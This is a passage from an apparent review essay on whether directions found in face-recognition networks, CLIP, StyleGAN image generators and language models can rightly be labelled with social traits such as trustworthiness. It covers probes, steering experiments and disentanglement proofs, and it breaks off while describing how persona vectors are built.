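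| Features | Average correlation with new ratings | Average drop after editing the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Identity network | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Object network | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Facial measurements | 0.38 | Not tested |

The identity network predicted the ratings best, and reducing its 128 units to 30 components made no difference. Its advantage was clearest when the researchers removed the colour or hair from a set of portraits, or evened out their brightness. These edits should hardly change how trustworthy a face looks, but they made the object network's predictions much worse. On the unedited portraits, the two networks explained almost the same variance in the ratings, and the measurements explained no additional variance.

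These results are good evidence that identity networks carry information about people's impressions, since the predictions worked for new faces and new raters. But predictions of dominance failed on the Facebook photographs.

The accuracy also depended heavily on how the researchers fitted the models. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. With ordinary regression, the identity network's average correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.24. The network, photographs and ratings were the same, so the two methods must have found different directions for the same traits.

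### When "trustworthy" predicts femininity better

Keles and colleagues then tested whether each model predicted only the judgement it was fitted to. The model for "feminine" also predicted ratings of how aggressive, competent, criminal and happy the faces looked. In one set of portraits, the model for "trustworthy" predicted ratings of "feminine" and "criminal" more accurately than ratings of "trustworthy".

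Suppose a network's activity encodes exactly how feminine a face looks but nothing else relevant to trustworthiness, and that ratings of femininity and trustworthiness have a correlation of 0.6. A probe trained to predict trustworthiness will find the femininity direction, because nothing else in the activity predicts the trustworthiness ratings. Even on new faces, its predictions will have a correlation of 0.6 with ratings of trustworthiness and 1 with ratings of femininity, so the probe measures femininity although it is labelled a trustworthiness probe.

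Noisy ratings could produce the same result even if the direction were named correctly. For example, a direction might perfectly match how trustworthy people find each face on average, and this impression might have a correlation of 0.8 with femininity. If noise in the trustworthiness ratings limits the direction's correlation with them to 0.7, the direction will predict femininity better than it predicts those ratings. With averages as reliable as Oosterhof and Todorov's, though, that limit would be about 0.95, so noise alone would seldom explain the result.

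Keles's team also found that traits with similar ratings had similar directions in the network. The correlation between the weights for two traits never differed significantly from the correlation between their ratings. This match is mostly a consequence of the method, so it is weak evidence that the network contains a trait space like ours. Ridge regression calculates the weights by multiplying the ratings by a matrix that depends on the network's activity, so similar ratings tend to give similar weights. We would expect much the same match if random numbers replaced the network's activity.

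### How to test the name

One way to test a label is to remove whatever a rival model predicts and see how much accuracy remains. Keles's team did this for predictions of other traits, using semi-partial correlations. Let X be people's ratings of trustworthiness, Y the predictions of the trustworthiness model and Z the predictions of the femininity model. The correlation between X and the part of Y that Z can't predict is

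(r(XY) − r(XZ) × r(YZ)) / √(1 − r(YZ)²).

If the trustworthiness model's predictions correlate with the ratings at 0.5, the femininity model's at 0.45, and the two models' predictions with each other at 0.9, then removing the part of the trustworthiness predictions that femininity explains lowers their correlation with the ratings to about 0.22, less than half the original. The remaining correlation is better evidence for the "trustworthiness" label, although something other than femininity might explain it too.

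The most important competing trait depends on the set of images. Removing the predictions for masculinity or femininity had the largest effect for the computer-generated faces and one set of portraits. For the other portraits, removing the trustworthiness predictions mattered most, and for the Facebook photographs, removing the attractiveness predictions did. Controlling for femininity may therefore be enough in one collection but not in another.

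A stronger test would use faces for which the usual correlation between the traits doesn't hold, like the ripe green apples in Pohl and colleagues' example. Researchers could fit a model to faces for which trustworthiness and femininity have a correlation of 0.6, then test it on faces for which the correlation is −0.3. In the test set, the model's predictions would have a correlation of −0.3 with ratings of trustworthiness if it had learned femininity, and a positive correlation if it had learned trustworthiness. The researchers would need to repeat the test for attractiveness, age and any resemblance to a smile.

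### Expressions and single units

Resemblance to a smile matters because networks trained to identify faces also carry information about expressions. In *Challenging the Classical View*, Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023) trained a network to identify 1,503 celebrities. They then kept that network fixed and fitted a new output layer to recognise seven expressions, using photographs from two viewing angles and testing it on a third. The new layer was right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent by chance and 53 per cent for a network trained on expressions.

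Learning to identify people made expressions easier to decode. Accuracy for expressions was only 18 per cent in the identity network's first layer and rose in the later ones, while an untrained network stayed near chance throughout. The directions that best separated people also became more nearly perpendicular to those that best separated expressions. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that a network has to separate identity from expression to recognise either reliably.

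A network trained to classify pictures of land recognised facial expressions 33 per cent of the time. It identified people 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the network trained on expressions. Being able to decode a property from a network is therefore weak evidence that the network's task requires it.

A "trustworthiness" direction in these networks might depend on traces of expression, since neutral faces that resemble smiling ones tend to look trustworthy. It might also depend on the layout of the face. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, edited photographs of 48 women. Moving the eyes or mouth changed the activity patterns in two networks trained to recognise identity more than swapping in another woman's eyes or mouth did, and the effect was largest for the distance between nose and mouth.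 Differences between the edited pictures themselves couldn't fully explain this.

Single units are no easier to name. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) found that individual units mixed information about identity, gender and viewpoint. Many units together predicted gender well, but single units did not. However, in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) found a subset of units that responded selectively to particular people and also helped to distinguish new faces. Manipulating the network showed that these units were important for recognising faces. This supports labelling them "useful for identity", but it doesn't tell us which feature of the face each unit responds to.

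### Does the network use the direction to recognise people?

In one sense, an identity network uses every direction along which people's patterns differ. Suppose Anna's and Ben's patterns are 2 apart along the trustworthiness direction and 1 apart in the rest of the space, so the squared distance between them is 4 + 1 = 5. If we delete the trustworthiness direction, the squared distance falls to 1, and the network is more likely to confuse them.

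But deleting any other direction along which the faces differed by 2 would do the same damage, whether or not it had a name. So the test for use shows that the network uses this difference between faces, but not that it uses it as information about trustworthiness. If everyone changed their minds about which faces look trustworthy, the network would recognise people just as well as before. By Shea's rule that the task helps to decide what a state represents, a description of the face's shape is a better label for the direction than "trustworthiness".

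Sex is more likely than trustworthiness to help a network recognise individuals, because two animals of different sexes can't be the same individual. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that recognises wild gorillas in camera-trap pictures. The network is DINOv3, a general vision model, trained further with a triplet loss. The data included 45,232 pictures, and the network received no labels for sex or age.

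The researchers fitted probes for sex and age, and tested them on gorillas that were absent from the training data of both the probes and the network. Given a picture of a male and one of a female, the sex probe would rank them correctly 91 per cent of the time. The figure for telling adults from younger gorillas was 89 per cent. The sex probe still worked well when the training set had only one picture of each gorilla. Probes for an arbitrary grouping, such as gorillas whose names come early in the alphabet, shouldn't work on new animals.

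DINOv3 already contained this information before it was trained to identify gorillas. Probes for sex did about as well on the original model as on the gorilla-trained one. The further training reorganised the information near the output, so that by the final layer the two models' sex directions had a cosine of only about 0.25.

To test whether the network used the sex direction, the researchers shifted the activity in a middle layer along it and ran the remaining layers as usual. They then checked which other gorilla was the closest match. At a moderate strength, the shift changed the match from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex for 24 per cent of the pictures. Shifts in random directions did this less than 4 per cent of the time. Fewer than 1 per cent of the altered patterns were unusually far from all the normal ones, so the shift hadn't simply scrambled the activity.

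This is much better evidence than decoding alone that the network uses the information. The results for age show why. The age probe was almost as accurate, but pushing activity along its direction had a substantial effect only once many patterns had left the normal range.

But the experiment tested a different task from the one the network had learned. Nolting and colleagues removed all other pictures of the same gorilla before looking for a match, because pictures of one gorilla lie so close together that steering could not otherwise have changed the result. The sex direction therefore affects which other gorilla seems most similar, but they haven't shown that the network uses it to recognise the same gorilla again. Random directions are also a weak comparison, since the gorillas may hardly differ along them. A stricter test would steer along a direction that separates two arbitrary groups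 of gorillas and count how many matches switch from one group to the other.

The probes could also have relied on features that merely correlate with sex. Young adult males fell between older males and adult females on the sex direction, which fits how male gorillas develop but would also fit a direction for body size. In pictures of nursing females, a map of the regions that influenced the probe often highlighted the infant, so the direction might partly represent the presence of an infant. In a smaller test on polar bears, two of the zoos had only females, so a probe could have identified sex from the enclosure.

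Neither Parde's nor Keles's team changed a network's activity, so their studies don't answer the equivalent question about traits. Researchers could remove the trustworthiness direction from a face network, count its mistakes in matching photographs of the same person, and compare that count with the results of removing other directions along which people differ just as much. If removing the trustworthiness direction caused no more mistakes than removing the others, we would have no reason to think it had a special role in recognising people.

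### Networks that learn from captions

Unlike face-recognition networks, vision-language models learn from text, which can mention a person's character. CLIP, for example, learns to match pictures with their captions by giving each picture and each piece of text a position in the same space. Researchers can therefore define a direction using words, without fitting a probe to ratings.

In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) used 43 versions of CLIP to measure how much closer each of 1,004 computer-generated faces was to a phrase such as "a photo of someone who is outgoing" than to the same phrase with "shy" in place of "outgoing". If all the patterns have a length of 1, this is the same as projecting the face on the difference between the two phrases. They then compared the results with people's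 average ratings. The table shows the average correlations for models that learned from different numbers of captioned pictures.

| Attribute | 80 million | 407 million | 2.32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Dominant | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Alert | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.29 |

Only the models with the most training data came close to people's impressions of trustworthiness, and even these did poorly on dominance. Across all 34 attributes, the models tended to do better when people agreed more. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that CLIP picks up impressions widely shared in the society that wrote the captions.

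The case that a network uses such a direction for its own task is stronger for CLIP than for an identity network. CLIP learned to match pictures with text, and a face's position along the direction determines which of the two phrases matches it better. But a label taken from words can still be wrong. Faces that CLIP placed towards "alert" tended to look less alert to people. Trustworthiness also correlated with cuteness in people's ratings, whereas in CLIP it correlated with looking smart and happy. The trustworthiness direction might therefore mean "likely to have a caption about a trustworthy person", which could depend on what kinds of people photographers and advertisers describe that way.

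To find out what such impressions depend on, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, used 18,000 artificial faces in which age, race, gender, smiling, lighting and pose varied separately. Smiling changed CLIP's associations with words for character more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. But changes in lighting moved a face closer to both favourable and unfavourable words, or further from both, so someone who measured only how close a face was to "friendly" could mistake better lighting for a friendlier appearance. Smiling generally brought faces closer to favourable words and further from unfavourable ones, but it also brought the faces of Asian and Black women closer to one group of unfavourable words, which included words for dishonesty.

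More recent work has extended these methods. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues edit only the face in real photographs, so that clothing and background can't explain a model's response to race or gender. In *Knowing You at First Glance*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a system based on a vision-language model to predict people's first impressions of personality directly from faces. A direction that its output depends on could therefore reasonably be named after a trait. The system would be wrong if it gave a high warmth score to a face that most people find cold.

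## Changing a face's apparent traits in image generators

An image generator turns a list of numbers into a picture, the reverse of what a face-recognition network does. Researchers can change the numbers, see how the face changes and ask people for their impressions of it. They can make a face look more trustworthy by moving the numbers in a particular direction. This doesn't settle what the direction means, because the meaning could come from the people who judge the faces.

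### From a code to a face

The main studies use StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN combines a generator network, which makes pictures from random numbers, with a discriminator network, which classifies pictures as generated or real. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator misclassifies its pictures as real photographs. The standard face version of StyleGAN2 was trained on 70,000 online portraits, without any information about what people thought of them.

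To make a face, the generator starts with 512 random numbers. Its first layers convert these into another 512 numbers, the face's code, and the remaining layers convert the code into a picture. The code is the activity of 512 units, so the space of codes is an activation space. Similar codes produce similar faces, and moving a code in a straight line changes the face gradually.

Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, fitted trait directions in this space. They predicted a face's average rating from its code z using the rule

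rating = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂.

This is a linear probe, and its weights w are the trait's direction. To alter a face, the researchers added a multiple of w to the face's code z and ran the generator on the result, z + βw.

Suppose each face's code had only two numbers and the fitted rule for the predicted rating were "50, plus 6 times the first, plus 8 times the second". A face at (1, 0) would have a predicted rating of 56. Adding 0.1 times the weights (6, 8) moves the face to (1.6, 0.8), where the prediction is 66. Subtracting the same amount moves it to (0.4, −0.8), where the prediction is 46.

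### A million ratings of a thousand faces

Peterson and colleagues generated about 10,000 faces and kept 1,004 that had no obvious flaws. They recruited 4,157 people online, mostly white Americans, to rate the faces on 34 attributes. These included age and hair colour as well as "trustworthy", "dominant" and "believes in god". At least 30 people rated each face on each attribute, for a total of 1,020,000 ratings. The researchers didn't define the attributes, so participants relied on their own understanding of the words.

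For most attributes, the codes explained between 50 and almost 80 per cent of the variance in the average ratings of new faces. Predictions for "familiar" were much worse, but people disagreed about which faces looked familiar, so even a perfect model would have done poorly.

About ten principal components of the codes were enough for most of this accuracy. In a ten-dimensional space, 34 directions can't all be at right angles, so many of them must overlap. The ratings overlapped too, with correlations of 0.93 between happiness and outgoingness and −0.81 between trustworthiness and dominance. Earlier research had found a correlation of about −0.2 for the second pair, and the inclusion of children's faces didn't explain the difference.

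The researchers ran 20 experiments with a total of 1,000 new participants to check that the directions worked. They tested ten attributes, each on 50 generated faces and 50 photographs of real people. To alter a photograph, they first searched for a code that reproduced it closely. They made three versions of every face, with predicted ratings at the average and half a standard deviation above and below it. People's ratings rose with the predicted ones in every experiment except the one on the familiarity of real faces.

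These experiments show that moving a face along these directions changes people's impressions of it, even if the face didn't originate in the generator. But each participant rated the faces only on the attribute the researchers had changed, so the ratings couldn't show whether the "trustworthy" faces also looked happier or more feminine. The pictures suggest that such side effects are common. Making a face look smarter sometimes gave it glasses, and making it look more trustworthy made it smile more.

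### Each person's own direction

*Face evaluation* argues that researchers need models of individual participants because complex judgements depend partly on who is judging. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* describes an older way to build such models, in which researchers cover a face with random visual noise. Participants repeatedly choose which of two noisy faces looks, for example, more threatening, and the average of their choices gives a blurry picture of what they were looking for.

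Generative reverse correlation replaces the noise with a face generator. Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2025) used it for a study in *Scientific Reports* and describe the method in *Supporting Information for Individualized Models of Social Judgments and Context-Dependent Representations*. Each participant sorted several hundred generated faces into three groups, such as trustworthy, untrustworthy and neither. The researchers subtracted the average code of the untrustworthy group from that of the trustworthy group to get the participant's direction. If the averages were (1, 2) and (−1, 1), the direction would be (2, 1). They added multiples of the direction to the average code of the "neither" group to picture what the participant had in mind.

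This method compares averages, so it picks up anything that tends to differ between the groups, and the choice of faces matters. Albohn and colleagues found that the standard generator produces mostly smiling faces, because people tend to smile in the online portraits it was trained on. They were concerned that this would bias participants' directions. In their first two experiments, they started from the codes of 2,484 real, neutral faces. For later experiments, they trained the generator further on 47,724 neutral portraits. They then ran an expression classifier on 30,000 generated faces from each version, and it labelled most faces from the standard version as happy and most from the new version as neutral.

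The new version removes only one of the two sources of smiles, because participants could still pick the neutral faces that most resemble smiling ones. According to a summary of the research by Chicago Booth, Albohn and Todorov's business school, smiles make women in particular look more trustworthy.

The personal directions seem to capture differences between people. In one experiment, participants rated faces made from their own directions and from other people's. Each step along a participant's own attractiveness direction raised their rating by 0.45 points, compared with 0.27 for other people's directions. For familiarity, the figures were 0.21 and 0.01, and for masculinity both were 0.55. Careless answers wouldn't explain why participants' own directions worked better for attractiveness and familiarity, because they would make everyone's directions less accurate.

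Albohn and colleagues also tested whether the directions changed other traits. Each step along the trustworthiness directions raised ratings of trustworthiness by 0.21 points and lowered ratings of masculinity by 0.33. Because the effect on masculinity was larger, someone who saw only these two numbers might have called the direction "femininity". The trustworthiness label could still be right, because the raters saw faces made from many people's directions and may not have shared those people's ideas of a trustworthy face.

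Another experiment divided trustworthiness into three kinds. One group of participants sorted faces by whether they would trust the person to fix their car, another by whether they would trust them to watch their child, and a third to invest their money. New raters then judged the resulting faces. The table shows how many points each kind of rating changed with each step along a direction.

| Direction | Trust to fix your car | Trust to watch your child | Trust to invest your money |
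|---|---|---|---|
| Car | +0.23 | −0.39 | +0.14 |
| Child | −0.09 | +0.58 | −0.12 |
| Money | +0.12 | −0.13 | +0.43 |

Making a face look more like a trustworthy mechanic made it look less suitable for minding a child. A direction labelled "trustworthy" must therefore mix these judgements, in a proportion that may depend on what the raters had in mind.

### Removing happiness from trustworthiness

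Researchers call directions entangled when moving a face along one also moves it along another. Suppose the directions for trustworthiness and happiness each have a length of 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. We can choose axes so that happiness is h = (1, 0) and trustworthiness is t = (0.8, 0.6). One step along t then moves the face 0.8 along h, so making a face look more trustworthy also makes it look happier. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) show in *InterFaceGAN* that if the numbers in the codes are independent and normally distributed, the cosine is also the correlation between the trustworthiness and happiness scores of random faces.

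To change one attribute without the other, they subtract the overlap, and Peterson and colleagues use the same method:

t − (t·h)h = (0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6).

The remainder has length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 and is at right angles to the happiness direction. If we stretch it back to length 1, a step along it doesn't change the happiness score, but it changes the trustworthiness score less than an equal step along the original direction would.

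| One step along | Change in happiness score | Change in trustworthiness score |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 1 | 0.8 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.8 | 1 |
| Trustworthiness with happiness removed | 0 | 0.6 |

The happiness direction raises the trustworthiness score more than the remainder does, so it is the better of the two for making faces look trustworthy.

When we remove one trait's direction from another's, whether the remainder still represents the original trait depends on why the two directions overlap. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, an earlier paper on InterFaceGAN, gives the example of age and glasses, which overlap because older people are more likely to wear glasses. Since age isn't part of what "glasses" means, the glasses direction should still add glasses after we remove age from it, and anyone can check this by looking at the picture.

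People may trust a face partly because it seems to be smiling, in which case removing happiness removes one cause of the impression. The remainder would be better described as "trustworthiness among equally happy faces", much as Oosterhof and Todorov's rotated direction was dominance with trustworthiness held fixed. Researchers could test this narrower name by asking people to rate the new faces for both attributes. The name would fit if trustworthiness ratings rose and happiness ratings didn't.

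We could remove other features too. If femininity is at right angles to happiness and has a cosine of 0.5 with trustworthiness, removing it as well leaves a length of √(1 − 0.64 − 0.25), or about 0.33. If trustworthiness is entirely a combination of visible features, removing them all leaves nothing. The generator could still make faces look trustworthy by changing those features alone.

### Why pictures alone don't supply the directions

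Peterson's and Albohn's teams needed people's judgements to find their directions. Other researchers have hoped that a network could find meaningful directions by itself, producing a "disentangled" code in which each number controls one factor, such as age. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without assumptions about both the network and the data.

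An example with two numbers shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose one generator draws faces from a code (a, s), where a controls age, s controls smiling, and both are independent, normally distributed random numbers. A second generator takes a code (u, v), calculates a = (u + v)/√2 and s = (u − v)/√2, and then draws the face as the first one would. If u and v are also independent and normally distributed, the two generators produce exactly the same faces equally often, so someone who saw only the pictures couldn't tell which code was used. But raising u by 1 in the second generator raises both age and smiling by 0.71.

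This example is a rotation, and it works because a cloud of normally distributed points looks the same from every side. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any code made of independent numbers, there are infinitely many ways to mix the numbers completely without changing how often each picture appears. The result rules out a method that works for all possible data, but networks might still succeed on real data that suit them.

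To see how well networks do in practice, the researchers trained more than 12,000 of them using six methods, including the β-VAE that Higgins and colleagues compared with macaque face cells. The seven data sets contained pictures of simple shapes, cars and toys whose true factors the researchers knew. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in how well the networks separated the factors. Method and settings together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random numbers that started the training. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good networks without using the true factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation*, a longer version of the paper, adds that measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

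Researchers have since looked for assumptions that make the factors recoverable. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines factors by how they affect the picture instead of how often their values occur together. In the simplest case, each factor changes its own set of pixels. A looser version lets the sets overlap, as long as no set contains another.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, allow factors to affect the same pixels. They assume that different factors always change the picture in directions at right angles to each other, and that every combination of values can occur, even if some are rare. They prove that, under some technical conditions, these assumptions determine the factors, apart from their order and scale. They trained 720 networks on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Networks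 that satisfied the first assumption recovered the factors much better than the others, often almost perfectly, even when the factors were correlated. Applying the method efficiently to large images remains an open problem.

Simon and colleagues present their proof as a challenge to the view that disentanglement is impossible without labels. The proof is also consistent with Locatello's theorem, since it depends on the kind of assumption that the theorem shows is necessary.

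Neither set of assumptions suits character traits very well. Making a face look happier and making it look more trustworthy both turn up the corners of the mouth, so the two changes are unlikely to be at right angles. If the trustworthiness change also affects the eyes and jaw, it may affect every pixel that a smile does, which Matthes and colleagues' looser condition rules out. A network that met these conditions might find separate factors for the mouth and the jaw, and a person would still have to name them. Researchers can instead use ratings to pick out one combination of features, but its name then comes from the question they asked the raters.

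### Does the generator represent the trait?

A direction in a generator passes the first two of Harding's tests, at least in a weak sense, because the codes carry information about how trustworthy a face will look and the generator uses the codes to draw the face. But almost any direction passes these tests. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the trustworthiness direction, so a step along it changes the predicted rating by about 4 per cent as much as an equal step along the trustworthiness direction. The trustworthiness direction is the one that changes the predicted rating most per step, and people's ratings determine which direction that is.

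This is the main reason to think that the meaning lies in the viewer. A dimmer switch labelled "cosy" can reliably make a room look cosy, but neither the switch nor the lamp represents cosiness. If everyone came to find bright rooms cosier, the label would be wrong even though the wiring was the same. Likewise, if people's impressions of faces changed, researchers would fit a different direction to the same generator. Albohn and colleagues found directions for many individual people in a single generator, and it's hard to see why any one of them should count as the generator's own.

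The method also works with labels that a face can't confirm. *Hyper-realistic reverse correlation of mental illness representations* describes a study in which 420 people judged whether 300 generated faces looked like those of people who had a condition such as bipolar disorder. Subtracting the averages gives a direction for each condition. These directions describe the participants' stereotypes, since the generator learned nothing about psychiatry.

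Moreover, the generator cannot be wrong about trustworthiness, because its task is to make pictures like the portraits it was trained on. It could fail at this task by producing smiling faces much more or less often than they occur in those portraits. But if researchers move a code along the trustworthiness direction and people distrust the new face, the researchers' prediction was wrong, and the picture may still be a good portrait.

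The case that the generator itself represents an attribute is stronger for visible attributes. Shen and colleagues found directions for pose, smiling, age, gender and glasses in generators trained without labels for these attributes. They used separate classifiers to score 500,000 generated pictures, then looked for the boundary between faces with and without each attribute, such as glasses. They conclude that a generator learns a disentangled, controllable representation of faces by learning to make them.

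To fool the discriminator, a generator has to learn which features go together. A smile that changed the mouth but not the cheeks would look fake, so a direction for smiling has to change several parts of the face together. We could treat the code as a set of instructions, one of which is "add glasses". Although an instruction can't be false, the generator can fail to carry it out, for instance by drawing only half a frame. The label "glasses" therefore has a standard of success that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions.

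"Make the face look trustworthy" could be an instruction of the same kind only if the generator treated the features involved as a group. To check, we could make a face smile, then make it more feminine, and so on, using a separate direction for each feature. If these edits together produced the same picture as one step along the trustworthiness direction, we wouldn't need to suppose that the generator had an instruction for the trait. If the trustworthiness direction instead coordinated the features in some further way that made the face more realistic, that would be some evidence for such an instruction.

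Generators that learn from captions differ because their training connects pictures with words such as "trustworthy". In *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 13,200 faces from written descriptions that combined a race, a gender and usually a word such as "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" or "attractive". They measured how similar the groups of faces were with CLIP, the network that matches pictures with text. Faces generated with favourable words tended to be more similar to the "attractive" faces, and those generated with unfavourable words to the "unattractive" ones. The pattern was strongest for Asian and Black women and inconsistent for white people. Doh and colleagues note that some of this pattern could come from CLIP rather than from the generator.

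In such a system, the word "trustworthy" affects the picture because of how captions used it, so the generator more plausibly represents something about the trait. It can also mistakenly draw a face that doesn't fit the description. But it may have learned something closer to "attractive". To find out, researchers could generate faces with each word, pair faces from the two sets that people find equally attractive, and ask which face in each pair looks more trustworthy.

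## Trait directions in language models

A language model predicts how a text will continue, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer of the network adds its output to that list. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. This list usually has thousands of numbers, so the model's state at any token is a point in an activation space with thousands of dimensions.

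A direction labelled "trustworthy" in this space might track either how trustworthy someone in the text seems, such as the author of a review, or how trustworthy the model's own replies are. This ambiguity doesn't arise for face networks because they have no behaviour of their own to judge.

### What the linear representation hypothesis says

Most of this research relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states in terms of an activation pattern h and a direction φ that stands for a concept. Under this hypothesis, the projection of h on φ measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h changes the model's behaviour to match.

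In its strong form, the hypothesis says that directions are the best way to represent every concept, so that any pattern is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

The weak form of the hypothesis is only that some concepts have such directions. Barez and colleagues count successful probes and steering experiments as support for this form, and describe the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

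Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a reason why predicting text might produce such directions. They assume that hidden concepts, such as a topic or a mood, generate both the text so far and the next token. They then prove that, under certain conditions, the model's final representation of the text is approximately

A × (the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities, given the text) + b,

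where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed list of numbers. If the text makes one concept more probable, the representation therefore moves in a fixed direction. But the proof starts from the assumption that the concepts exist. It tells us that honesty would have a direction if honesty were one of the concepts behind the text, and it can't tell us whether it is.

### Who is the clever one?

A plain sum of directions leaves out how the parts of a sentence fit together. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that adding the directions for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same result for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". Likewise, if a sentence describes an honest doctor and a rude lawyer, a sum containing "honest" and "rude" doesn't show which of them is honest.

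Under one proposal, networks combine each word with its role by multiplying every number for the word by every number for the role. For example, if "honest" is (1, 0) and "rude" is (0, 1), and the roles "describes the subject" and "describes the object" are also (1, 0) and (0, 1), then an honest subject is (1, 0, 0, 0) and a rude object is (0, 0, 0, 1). A sentence with both is represented by their sum, (1, 0, 0, 1). A sentence with a rude subject and an honest object has a different representation, (0, 1, 1, 0).

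In this example, honesty has one direction for subjects and another, at right angles to it, for objects, so a probe fitted to sentences about honest subjects would not work for honest objects. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, show that researchers can construct working linear probes from representations of this kind, so we can't tell from a successful probe whether the model uses a plain sum or something more structured.

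McCoy and colleagues also edited a network's activity for the input "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", changing the role of "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object. The network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is good evidence that the network uses information about who has the trait, because the edit changed who had it and left the trait itself alone.

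### Directions made from opposite words

Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard and kind–cruel. Three dimensions summarise the ratings well: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) tested whether language models arrange words in the same way. It used each word's embedding, the list of numbers that the model looks up for the word before any layer processes it.

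To make a kind–cruel direction, researchers took ten pairs of opposites with roughly that meaning, subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, scaled the differences to the same length and averaged them. They made 28 such directions and measured the cosine between each one and the embeddings of 301 words. Ratings of the same words came from a survey of 1,750 Americans. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the cosines correlated with the ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale.

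Directions for related scales also overlapped. In one model, the cosine between two scales' directions correlated at 0.76 with the correlation between people's ratings on those scales. Three principal components accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variance in the words' positions on the 28 scales. If the scales were unrelated, three components would account for about 11 per cent.

| Data | First component | Second component | Third component |
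|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings of faces | Valence | Dominance | Dropped |
| People's ratings of words | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
| Word embeddings | Evaluation | "Vibrancy" | Roughly activity |

Evaluation resembles the valence that Oosterhof and Todorov found in face ratings, and potency resembles dominance. The embeddings reproduced only evaluation clearly. Their second component ran from words such as "plain" to words such as "spicy" and "fiery". In the survey, the scales most closely related to the potency component were passive–active and slow–fast. Kozlowski and colleagues chose to read it as weakness versus power because the words at its ends were "lazy" and "soft" on one side and "sword" and "army" on the other.

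They then asked a model whether it associated "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel", shifted the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful", and asked again. Such shifts changed the answers on other scales in proportion to the cosine between the direction of the shift and the direction of the scale, much as moving a face along one trait direction in an image generator changes its other traits. In the smallest model, the effect averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of directions.

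These side effects don't show that the labels are wrong. People associate beauty with kindness, so a direction that matches what people mean by "kind" should overlap with "beautiful". When the researchers transformed the space to make its directions more independent, agreement with people's ratings fell by about 20 per cent.

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated the tests in the middle layers, with 360 words and 32 scales. Correlations with people's ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. The first component again matched people's, while the second and third matched less well. The three components together spanned much the same three-dimensional space as people's, so the mismatch was mainly a rotation of the axes within that space.

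The survey included a trustworthy–untrustworthy scale, but Kozlowski and Boutyline left it out of their analysis because it was too similar to true–untrue. That is sensible when looking for a few underlying dimensions, but their results therefore can't show whether "trustworthy" corresponds to anything in the model that "true" doesn't.

### From contrasting prompts to a persona vector

A word's position along kind–cruel concerns what people associate with the word. In 2025, Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions for the model's own character. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe and adapt the method, which goes as follows:

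1. Researchers describe a trait, such as being evil, and write instructions that ask for it and instructions that ask for its opposite.
2. The model answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction. One question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
3. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that score too low.
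4. At one layer, they average the residual-stream activity over the tokens of each remaining answer.
5. They subtract the average for the opposite from the average for the trait. The result is the persona vector.

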